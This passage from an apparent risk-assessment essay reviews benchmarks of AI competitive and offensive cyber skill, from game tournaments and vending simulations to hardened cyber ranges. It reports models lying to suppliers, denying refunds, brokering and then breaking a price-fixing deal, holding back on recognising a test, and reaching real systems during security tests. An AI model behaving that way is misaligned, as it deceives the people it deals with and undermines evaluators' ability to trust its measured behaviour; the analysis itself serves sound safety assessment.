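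This result is odd because GPT-5 mini had the lowest Core War rating of all eight models when they played one another. Yang and colleagues call the ladder "broadly consistent" with the main leaderboard, but by their own definition its order is nearly the reverse. If the ranks ran the other way, the ladder would agree closely with the main results, and the large gap the paper describes between models and human experts would be easier to see. The ranks may therefore be misnumbered. Until someone checks the data, we can't use the ladder to tell whether models that beat other models also beat human programs.

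Yang and colleagues still state in the summary of their 2026 conference version that top models lose every round against expert human programmers. The full paper shows only that Claude Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against one expert's program. A model that loses every round to a champion may still beat most other competitors.

### Chess, poker and Werewolf

Newer models have played one another in Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a company that hosts data-science competitions. The platform began with chess, and Kelly (2026) explains in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google DeepMind added poker and Werewolf because real decisions rarely rest on complete information. The models play the games directly, in text, without tools.

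*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports chess, poker and Werewolf results for models available in February 2026. In chess, each pair of models played 40 games, and a model lost if it failed four times in a row to produce a legal move. In poker, each pair played 20,000 hands, and the organisers dealt every sequence of cards twice, with the players' seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck. The models also played about 31,500 games of Werewolf, in which two secret werewolves try to eliminate six villagers, who debate and vote on whom to expel. The game rewards both lying and catching liars.

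| Model | Chess (of 11) | Poker (of 10) | Werewolf (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1st | 8th | 1st |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2nd | 6th | 2nd |
| o3 | 3rd | 2nd | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 4th | 1st | 3rd |
| Grok 4 | 5th | 3rd | 7th |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6th | 9th | 6th |
| GPT-5 mini | 7th | 10th | 8th |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8th | 4th | 4th |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9th | 5th | 5th |

A rank correlation of 1 means two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation between chess and poker rankings is only about 0.16 across the ten models that played both games. The correlation between chess and Werewolf is about 0.62 across eight models. These figures are rough because they cover so few models, but they don't support the idea of a single skill at beating opponents. Although poker and Werewolf both involve hidden information, Gemini 3 Pro came first in one and eighth in the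 other.

Gemini 3 Pro played poker too cautiously. When it had posted the big blind, the larger of the two compulsory bets, and the other player raised, it folded 44% of the time. GPT-5.2 folded 8% of the time in the same position and won about 47 big blinds per 100 hands overall, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 15. Gemini 3 Pro also lost 65% of its matches against GPT-5 mini. A rating averaged over opponents would not have predicted this, because GPT-5 mini lost so heavily to other models that it finished last by a wide margin.

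The chess ratings partly measure a task skill, keeping track of the board. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the two weakest players, each needed more than five retries per game to find a legal move, and often more than ten. Most of the errors came late in the game, when the position no longer resembled a well-known opening. A model that has lost track of the board can't outwit its opponent. Fixing this problem would raise its contest score without making it better at reading an opponent.

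Results also depend on the form of the contest. GPT-5 mini's poker programs ranked second of eight in CodeClash, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but when the two models played poker themselves, GPT-5 mini finished last and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a steady profit. The other competitors differed, but GPT-5 mini seems to be much better at writing poker programs than at playing poker. An attacker can choose whichever form suits the model, so a poor result in one form is weak evidence of safety.

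### The same business, alone and against rivals

Vending-Bench comes close to a controlled comparison, because models run much the same simulated business with and without competitors. The full figures from Andon Labs for the September 2026 runs are:

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance against rivals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
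| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Claude Opus 5.5 lost the smallest share of its income to competition. It may cope better with rivals, or it may have had less to lose because it was earning less from the same customers. Its $164 lead over Grok 4.7 is too small to show which model is better, because the competition had only four games, and even the five-run averages on Andon Labs' solo leaderboard have margins of error of about $1,000 to $2,100.

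The evidence is weaker for the earlier reversal, in which GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in competition despite a lower solo rank. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) cites a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5. Altman cited Andon Labs' results and added that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Claude Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied customers refunds.

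Other winners have been less honest. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for, and Andon Labs describes it as the first GPT model it has seen lie to suppliers. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a game in July between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. All three were buying drinks at $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to sell for no less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Solo runs can reveal lies to suppliers, but this tactic could only appear in a game with rivals.

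Model rankings can differ more between two sets of tasks than between the solo and competitive versions of Vending-Bench. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra on both of its main indices, by 70 to 67 for coding agents and by five points for general ability. In the solo vending test, Claude Fable 5.1 earned $5,422 and GPT-6 Astra $15,515, almost three times as much. A contest win by GPT-6 Astra might therefore reflect skill at running a business, though someone who had seen only the two indices might attribute it to a special talent for contests.

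Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two leading models on Epoch AI's overall index, did no better. It came 12th in the solo test in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article. The model recognised the simulation and recalled details from the paper describing it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It also bargained weakly and missed wholesale prices by placing only small orders. Some of its suspicion was justified, because the test does include dishonest suppliers. If a model holds back because it thinks it is in a test, its score reflects its disposition as well as its ability, and it might do better against opponents it believed were real.

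Both versions of the test also ignore cost. A simulated year costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. For the price of one copy of Astra, someone could run nearly eight copies of Sol, which earns 93% as much as Astra. In a real conflict, the extra copies might matter more than the difference in rank.

### Forecasting and persuasion against people

The contests so far were between models, but forecasting tournaments also include people. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The cup is open to both humans and machines, and no AI had won it before. Luck affects who wins an open tournament, so a comparison of teams is better evidence. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on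 questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, down from 20 points a year earlier.

Forecasters in a tournament all do the same job, and none can make another's forecast worse. The tie therefore shows that bots have caught up with professionals at a task rather than in a contest. An AI that could forecast a rival's decisions might well gain an advantage, but the rival would then have a reason to become unpredictable. Nothing in these tournaments reacts to a forecast in that way.

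Persuasion is closer to a contest, because the target can resist. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues compared a model with human persuaders in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). People earned money for correct answers in an online quiz while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for success. Some persuaders argued for the right answer and others for a wrong one. People chose the answer their persuader favoured about eight percentage points more often when the persuader was the model, and the model's advantage was larger when it argued for a wrong answer.

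When the persuader argues for a wrong answer, the two sides have opposed interests, because a quiz taker who gives in loses money. The model, already old by 2026 standards, won that contest against ordinary people. But the human persuaders were recruited online and were not professional negotiators or fraudsters. The targets often had no firm view on the questions, and unlike employees, they could not ask a colleague or check a source. The model's advantage also shrank as the quiz went on, which suggests that people began to adapt.

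### How a weak player beat a superhuman one

The clearest case of an average score hiding a weakness comes from the board game Go. KataGo is a program that plays far better than any human. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). The attacker practised against a frozen copy of KataGo until it found positions that KataGo misjudged. Its best-known strategy is to let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, and then surround the ring. KataGo does not detect the threat until it is too late to save the stones. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

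Human amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go. The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that one of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, had learned the attacker's trick and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a leading program, without a computer's help during play.

An ordinary rating would not have revealed this. KataGo's rating came from games against opponents who were trying to play good Go and never created the positions it misread. A risk assessment that treated the rating as a measure of robustness would have been badly wrong.

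Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three ways to fix the flaw. One defence trained the program on examples of the attack, another trained it through repeated rounds against new attackers, and the third replaced the type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program.

This history supports the people who want contests with adaptive opponents, but it also weakens one of their fears. If a very strong AI can have flaws like KataGo's, people might find and exploit them, given enough practice. But the attacker could play a frozen copy of KataGo any number of times, while humanity would not get a long series of rematches against an AI that was trying to take over. An AI attacking a company could also lack practice, unless the company relied on a defensive model that anyone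 could download.

### A lag or a lasting difference

A risk assessor can use task scores and add a delay if contest skill merely arrives later than task skill, but not if the two are different skills. Much of the evidence that models do poorly in contests comes from old models. CodeClash tested models from 2025, and *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) tested even older ones. In the SKATE contest, models set one another programming puzzles, ideally ones that the setter could solve and its rivals could not. In one experiment, four models received varying amounts of information about how their rivals had done on earlier puzzles. Some then adjusted the difficulty, but the final rankings hardly changed, and Gould and colleagues concluded that the models made little strategic use of the information.

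Newer models seem better at winning contests. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares how people and models did against the same simple bots. The leading models won more often than the people, and the analysis attributes their advantage to more complex modeling of the opponent's next move. But the bots did not adapt, so the result shows skill at finding a fixed pattern. An opponent who knew the model was looking for patterns could create false ones.

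Gaps can also close quickly. The professionals' 20-point lead in forecasting vanished within about a year. In the vending simulation, Grok 4.3 ended its solo year with $35 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537, so the earlier result did not show a lasting inability to run a business. Progress is uneven, though, and Claude Opus 5.5 earned about $1,900 less than the older Claude Opus 5.

The case for a lasting difference rests mostly on Go, where a simple weakness remained despite years of progress in average strength. Language models may be similar, or they may be able to recognise an unfamiliar trick and reason about it as KataGo could not. The results in this section don't show which, because no contest between language models included an attacker trained for a long time to exploit one particular model.

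To tell a lag from a lasting difference, testers could run several generations of models against opponents of known strength, such as the human programs in the CodeClash ladders, and record each generation's score on tasks that need the same skills. More of the usual leaderboards won't settle the question, because ratings can stay level while every model improves. If each generation reached a given contest level a fixed time after reaching the matching task level, the gap would be a lag. If task scores kept rising while results against the same opponents stalled, the difference would look lasting. Testers would also need opponents who prepare for each new model.

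### From beating models to beating people and institutions

A program that beats a strong opponent may still lose to weaker ones. The program that beat KataGo, a Go system that beats every human, lost to amateurs. A model that defeats other models may likewise be exploiting faults that people don't share, such as readily believing an unknown rival's promise about prices.

A model that loses to other models may still be strong enough to beat most people. The tournaments give models some help that a real opponent would not. In Game Arena's poker matches, both players saw each other's cards after every hand, even when one folded, so that they could learn each other's habits faster.

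Institutions differ from individual players because they can change the rules. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues measured the effect of rules in Werewolf while trying to make the game fair. Gemini 3 Pro played all eight roles in 500 games under each set of rules, so both sides had equal ability. Under the standard rules, the villagers won 73% of games. Their win rate fell to 57% after the researchers stopped the villagers' doctor from protecting itself or protecting the same player twice in a row, made tied votes eliminate nobody, and rotated the order of speaking and voting.

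A company can similarly require two people to approve a payment, or require staff to confirm unusual requests by telephone. If a few rules can change the win rate between equal players by 16 percentage points, results under one set of rules are a poor predictor of results under another. The vending simulation has few rules of this kind. In a real city, a seller who broke a price-fixing deal could lose future partners, and all the sellers could be prosecuted for making it.

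Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models compete in the real economy. They think up their own businesses, open websites and try to sell to real customers, who can also buy from established companies. In early December 2026, all 15 businesses on its page were losing money, and they had made 12 sales between them. Losses ranged from $18 for Exhibit Volume, which had sold nothing, to $503 for Same Day Funeral Programs, which had made two sales.

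This is weak evidence that models can't compete with people. New businesses often lose money at first, and the benchmark doesn't compare the models with human founders who had the same budget. At this stage, a ranking by profit also favours whichever model has spent the least. But the benchmark has real opponents and customers, which the simulations lack. If some of these businesses were still growing after a year, and human founders who started with the same money had mostly failed, that would be better evidence that models can compete with people than any number of wins over other models.

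## What cyber tests without defenders say about real attacks

Most tests of AI hacking have no defenders, but they are the main public evidence on how much damage a model could do to computer networks. A risk assessor therefore has to judge how much lower a high score would be if someone were defending the target.

### From single flaws to whole networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, and then built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. Before April 2025, no model could complete any at that level.

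Each challenge tests one skill, whereas a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. AISI built a range called The Last Ones to test whether a model could chain such steps together. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

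The score also depends on the tester's computing budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and that models were still making progress at that limit.

If all 32 steps were equally hard, finishing 30% of the time would imply a success rate of about 96% per step, and the average attempt would get through about 18 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22, which suggests that the hardest steps came late. A model that improved at one late step could go from rarely finishing to usually finishing without becoming much better at hacking in general.

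A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. The earlier version finished it in 3 of 10. That rise is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because two equally good models that finish about half the time would differ by at least 3 in ten attempts each about a quarter of the time. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts.

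The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access to them. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the strongest models.

Within months, leading models had nearly reached the top score. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the simulation. The US standards agency NIST found that the most capable American models reached 28.5 of the 32 steps on average, against 17 for the Chinese model Kimi K3 and 11 for GLM-5.2. The test could still separate the leaders from weaker models, but even a much better hacker could have scored only 3.5 steps higher than the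 leaders' average.

### A hardened network with nobody on guard

AISI responded by building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence, helped review its security design. The builders did not deliberately leave a route through the defences. A model was given a starting machine and no passwords, and its only objective was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems.

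AISI announced its test results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which Constantin confirms in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

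Zorz gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra's as 42.6 hours, at a cost of $429, so the five hours in Constantin's headline can't be the typical time. Twelve successes in a row also don't prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would manage the same streak about one time in 20.

Zero Energy separated models that The Last Ones could hardly distinguish, since GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones but got nowhere on Zero Energy, the harder range. But Zero Energy has already stopped separating the two Astra models, except by time and cost. AISI also saw models form hypotheses about the network, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, which had not happened on any of its earlier ranges. This is evidence that they can work out an attack that nobody has prepared for them, which is part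 of OpenAI's definition of its "Critical" level of cyber capability.

The result came with many conditions, and they don't all point the same way.

| Condition in Zero Energy | Compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| The models' cyber safeguards were off. | Easier, unless the attacker can get round the safeguards |
| Security software ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to incidents. | Easier |
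| A setup error in a router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. | Easier |
| Some of Windows' built-in protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation. | Easier, where the target uses it |
| The software updates dated from before September 2026. | Easier, where the target updates promptly |
| The network was small and used no cloud services. | Unclear |
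| It had no real users and no neglected old systems. | Probably harder, because attackers exploit both |
| Each model worked alone on a limited budget. | Harder than with a skilled person directing it |

Nobody has measured how large these effects are, but the setup error can't explain the whole result. If GPT-5.6 Sol started from the same position, as one would expect in a comparison, it had the same extra access and still failed every run.

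The lack of a response team could matter more than the lack of automated defences. The median attack lasted more than 15 hours, and defenders who noticed it at any point could have disconnected machines or changed passwords. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges with automated defences on some machines, models changed their attacks until they got past those defences.

Staying unnoticed may also be a different skill from breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% success in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for the older model, and 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. In evasion tests it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. If that pattern holds, the jump on Zero Energy would overstate how much better the newer model does against active defenders.

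Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, although it beat AISI's hardened network 11 times. The two testers probably meant different things by "hardened", which has no fixed definition. A claim that a model can beat a hardened network is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the network's defences.

Rankings from such tests can also depend on the software used with the models. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the consultancy Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and that only Claude Mythos finished. Adding a cheap piece of software to manage the models' work then closed the gap between Mythos and the others. Booz Allen has a commercial interest because it sells cyber services, but the result is a reason not to treat a model as harmless because it fails without such software.

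### How a small chance of detection changes the odds

A simple calculation shows how much difference defenders could make. The number of steps comes from The Last Ones, and the other figures are invented. Suppose a model completes each of the 32 steps 99% of the time, and one failure ends the attempt:

chance of finishing = 0.99³² = 72%

Now suppose defenders have a 3% chance at every step of noticing the attack and stopping it:

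chance of finishing = (0.99 × 0.97)³² = 27%

The model is as capable as before, but it succeeds less than half as often. A 3% chance sounds small, yet over 32 steps it gives defenders a 62% chance of catching an attacker who makes no mistakes. The attacker can answer by trying again. With ten independent attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − 0.27)¹⁰ = 96%

So the same attacker looks strong without defenders, weak with them, and almost unstoppable with retries. Each of these figures depends on different assumptions.

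| Success per step | Detection per step | One attempt succeeds | At least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 72% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 53% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 3% | 27% | 96% |
| 99% | 10% | 2% | 22% |
| 95% | 3% | 7% | 53% |
| 99% | 3%, and the first detection shuts the attacker out for good | 27% | 33% |

The 72% depends on how reliable the model is at each step, and on the steps being about equally hard. The 27% also depends on how often defenders notice an attack and whether they act in time. If they investigate only one alarm in three, a 3% chance of being detected at each step becomes a 1% chance of being stopped, and the attacker succeeds about half the time.

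The 96% depends mostly on the attempts being independent. If all ten target the same company, defenders who catch one can close the route it used and watch for the next. In the extreme case where the first detection ends the campaign, the attacker's chance of success is only 33%. But if the attacker tries ten different companies that don't warn one another, the chance of breaking into at least one is 96%, and the attacker will break into two or three on average. Criminals who will extort anyone therefore have far better odds than a spy who needs the files of one specific company.

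Retrying also doesn't help if the model lacks a skill that the target requires. If the 27% meant that a model always beats 27% of networks and never beats the rest, ten attempts on one network would be no more likely to succeed than one. Zero Energy looked more like this case, because each model either won every completed run or lost every run. But on The Last Ones, Mythos Preview won some attempts and lost others on the same network.

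Real organisations vary widely in how well they detect attacks. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) describes simulated attacks that staff of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) carried out on two organisations that run critical infrastructure. The attackers gained extensive control at both, but one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion while the other detected nothing, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

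The two exercises show that the undefended case is realistic for some important targets, where the 72% in the example would be closer to the truth than the 27%. They also cast doubt on the assumption that one detection ends an attack, unless CISA's team carried on by agreement after the first organisation had caught it. Because there were only two exercises and the attackers were human, the results can't be used to estimate an average for AI.

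Testers could get better figures from a range if they recorded which steps set off alarms and penalized the model for being detected. Without a penalty, the model would have no incentive to avoid detection, and testers would overestimate how easily defenders could catch an attacker who was trying to hide.

### Fifteen-minute matches between attackers and defenders

Some tests put attackers and defenders on the network at the same time. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, used an attack-and-defence version of capture the flag. Two AI teams received identical vulnerable computers, and each had to protect its own while breaking into the other's. Each team had one agent attacking and another defending simultaneously, and all four agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had full administrative access to its own machine, while the attacker knew only its target's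 address. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and a team lost points if its services stopped working.

The researchers ran 23 matches, which gave them 46 team results.

| What the team achieved | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Its attacker got into the rival's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Its defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Its defender fixed a flaw and services stayed fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
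| The same, and no attacker got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders seem to have a large lead if fixing one flaw counts as success, and chance would rarely produce a gap that big. The lead disappears if they also have to keep their services running. In 14 of the 25 cases where a defender had fixed something, the team failed to keep everything running. Defenders often damaged their own systems by changing settings that had nothing wrong with them. A hospital would have the same problem with an AI that closed a security hole by taking patient records offline.

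Balassone and colleagues present the result as evidence against the claim that AI favours attackers. The evidence is weak, because failing to find a difference does not show that the two sides are equal. When services had to stay up, attackers were 4 percentage points ahead, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 22 points ahead to 14 points behind, so the data are compatible with a large advantage for either side.

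The percentages also score attack and defense separately, so both sides can succeed or fail in the same contest. A defender who fixes one flaw and an attacker who gets in through another both count as successful, and if neither agent finds anything, both count as failures. Twelve matches ended in draws, and in the most common result no team captured a flag and every service stayed up. Only three of the 11 decisive wins came from capturing flags. In the other eight, the winning team had kept its own services running better.

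The matches have other limits as evidence about attacks in late 2026. The researchers tested only one model, from May 2025, and people had to step in when agents went off track. The 15-minute matches were also too short for most multi-step attacks; GPT-6.2 Astra spent 15 hours on Zero Energy. Two of the seven authors, Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches, are affiliated with Alias Robotics, the security company that developed the agent software in the study, and the paper urges defenders to adopt such software. The finding that defenders broke their own services is less suspect than the others because it does not make the product look good.

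### Longer tests against live defenders

By 2026 the same group was running contests that lasted hours. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) cites the group's earlier work, in which adding an AI defender reduced attackers' success by between 0% and 55%. In the 32-step example, a 55% reduction would correspond to a detection chance of about 2.5% per step, so the 3% in the example is slightly higher than the best AI defender in those tests achieved.

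The new study consists of 20 experiments on two professional cyber ranges, one modelled on a business network and the other on a military one. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked while imitating one of five government-linked hacking groups. The defender, either another copy of Opus 4.6 or a smaller model from Alias Robotics, had 30 minutes to prepare before the attack, then monitored alerts and could block connections or lock accounts. A full session lasted about six hours.

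The attackers won all ten experiments on the business network, where they took over between two and 12 machines. On the military network, all ten ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. Changing the hacking group or the defender did not change the outcome on either network.

That pattern suggests that a network's design can matter more than who defends it, at least when the defender is an AI that started only half an hour before the attacker. But every experiment included a defender, so the study can't show how much the defenders contributed. In the group's earlier tests, an unopposed attacker needed about 48 hours to take over a military-grade range, compared with four hours for a business one. An attacker with five and a half hours might therefore have failed on the military network even if nobody had defended it.

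Balassone and colleagues reply that more time would have changed nothing, because the attackers had stopped finding new approaches and were repeating the same scans long before the end. That may be right for Opus 4.6, but a newer model might not get stuck. To settle this, testers would have to run the same attacker on each network with and without the defender, allowing enough time for it to win when unopposed.

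Opus 4.6 completed only half the steps on average in The Last Ones, a range with no defenders, yet it won every time on a different business network with a defender. The standards for success differed, because an attacker in the newer study could win by taking three machines. Still, a tester who knew only the first result might have concluded that the model was too weak to beat a defended network.

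No public test has yet pitted the strongest models of late 2026 against an experienced human security team on a network the team knows well. AISI said in April that it planned to build ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has a hardened network and security software, but no real-time incident response.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Evidence from real attacks lagged well behind the test scores. AISI reported Mythos Preview's success in April, and in June the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. In late September, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Over the summer, models from four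 developers accidentally reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means.

At the start of November, the head of the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. In one month, developers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the kernel of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that experts had still not seen a matching increase in attackers exploiting flaws.

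Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements can both be true, because an attacker can use AI without relying on newly discovered flaws. Reports also lag behind attacks, since an organisation may need weeks to notice an intrusion and longer to work out that the attacker used AI. A month with few reported attacks after a strong test result is therefore poor evidence that the test exaggerated the danger.

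NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) attributes the attacks to the use of "agentic offensive frameworks", software that security professionals designed to test their own defences. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave attackers no new capabilities. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In the agency's annual review, NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly forecasts that AI will change the speed and scale of attacks but not what attackers want.

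In the 32-step example, AI had mainly increased the number of attempts, while the chance of success on each could stay low. Most test scores don't reflect how many attempts an attacker could make, but the cost of a run gives some idea. The Decoder reports that one full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make 71 with DeepSeek. If each attempt targeted a different company and had a 2% chance of success, the attacker would have a 76% chance of getting into at least one.

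The NCSC said that attackers were using cheap open models or buying illegal access to commercial ones. The open models were about seven months behind the leading models on The Last Ones and were far from finishing it reliably. The rise in attacks therefore probably came in good part from models that would rank as second-rate on most capability tests. A risk assessment based only on whether the best model could finish a range would have missed these models.

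This record describes "a marked rise" without giving a count, and part of that rise may reflect investigators getting better at recognising AI tools. It also omits attacks that nobody noticed, which biases it towards clumsy attackers. The recorded attacks needed only familiar weaknesses to succeed, so they give little information about whether AI could defeat a well-guarded network.

Tests without defenders do support AISI's narrower conclusion from April, that models could attack weakly defended networks. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on the day they came out, without waiting for real attacks on hardened networks. Its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), says that AI's progress changes how every organisation should calculate its risk.

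### The same skills in defence

Defenders can use the same models to search their own systems without needing anyone's permission. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a June 2026 case study from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes the UK government's weekly sessions across nine public organisations, where teams used models to scan code that the government had already made public. They recorded 407 findings in a month, some of which could have let an outsider take control of a service or read private data. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

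The AI cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding. That figure excludes the cost of staff, who did much of the work. In one team, a person checked every line of the results and removed the false alarms. Some findings were known problems that the organisation already had other protection against. The centre concluded that agents produce possible flaws far faster than people can check them, and that finding a flaw isn't the same as fixing it.

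AISI ran a smaller trial on a test copy of its own research platform. In two weeks, its staff and a range of models found and fixed several real faults. AISI says one previously unnoticed fault would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

In the government trial, the way teams organised the work mattered more than which model they used. Many models performed about equally well at scanning code once people had split the job into small, well-defined stages. Booz Allen found a similar result for attacks. If both results are right, neither defenders nor attackers need the most advanced model to benefit.

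The human checks help explain why an NCSC official, Dave Chismon, thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker usually loses only one attempt when an agent makes a mistake, but a government department may shut down a public service, just as the defending agents often shut down their own machines in the 15-minute matches.

These trials are also task measures, because nobody was attacking the systems during the search. They show that models can find real flaws at a low price, but not how many flaws remain. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's zero-day model, the share still undiscovered gives an attacker an opening. If defenders had found 407 flaws, attackers would have little left to find if the total were 450, but plenty if it were 4,000.

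A second, independent search would give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain unfound. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws, another finds 80 in the same code, and 40 appear on both lists. The second team has found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it also found 40% of all the flaws in the code, the total is about 200. The two teams found 140 different flaws between them, so they missed about 60. This estimate would be too low if both teams used the same model, because they would tend to find and miss the same flaws.

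## What wargames measure

In a wargame, players make decisions in a simulated conflict, and an umpire or a computer works out the consequences. AI researchers use two kinds. In the first, language models play states or their leaders, often against an opponent who responds to each move. Most cyber tests have no such opponent. In the second, people play officials facing a crisis that AI has caused.

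### One turn of a simulated crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. A turn has five steps:

1. Each model reads the scenario, a profile of its leader, the state of both sides' forces and a record of recent turns.
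2. It writes an assessment of its opponent, of itself and of the situation.
3. It predicts the opponent's next action.
4. It declares an intended action, called a signal, and then chooses its real action, which may differ. The 30 options range from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and cities.
5. The computer reveals both actions at once and works out who has gained territory.

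Each option has a value, hidden from the models, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side whose action has the higher value gains territory in proportion to the gap. A lead of five points wins the game outright. Fighting also wears down both sides' forces, and every nuclear action has a 5–15% chance of an accident that pushes it one to three steps higher.

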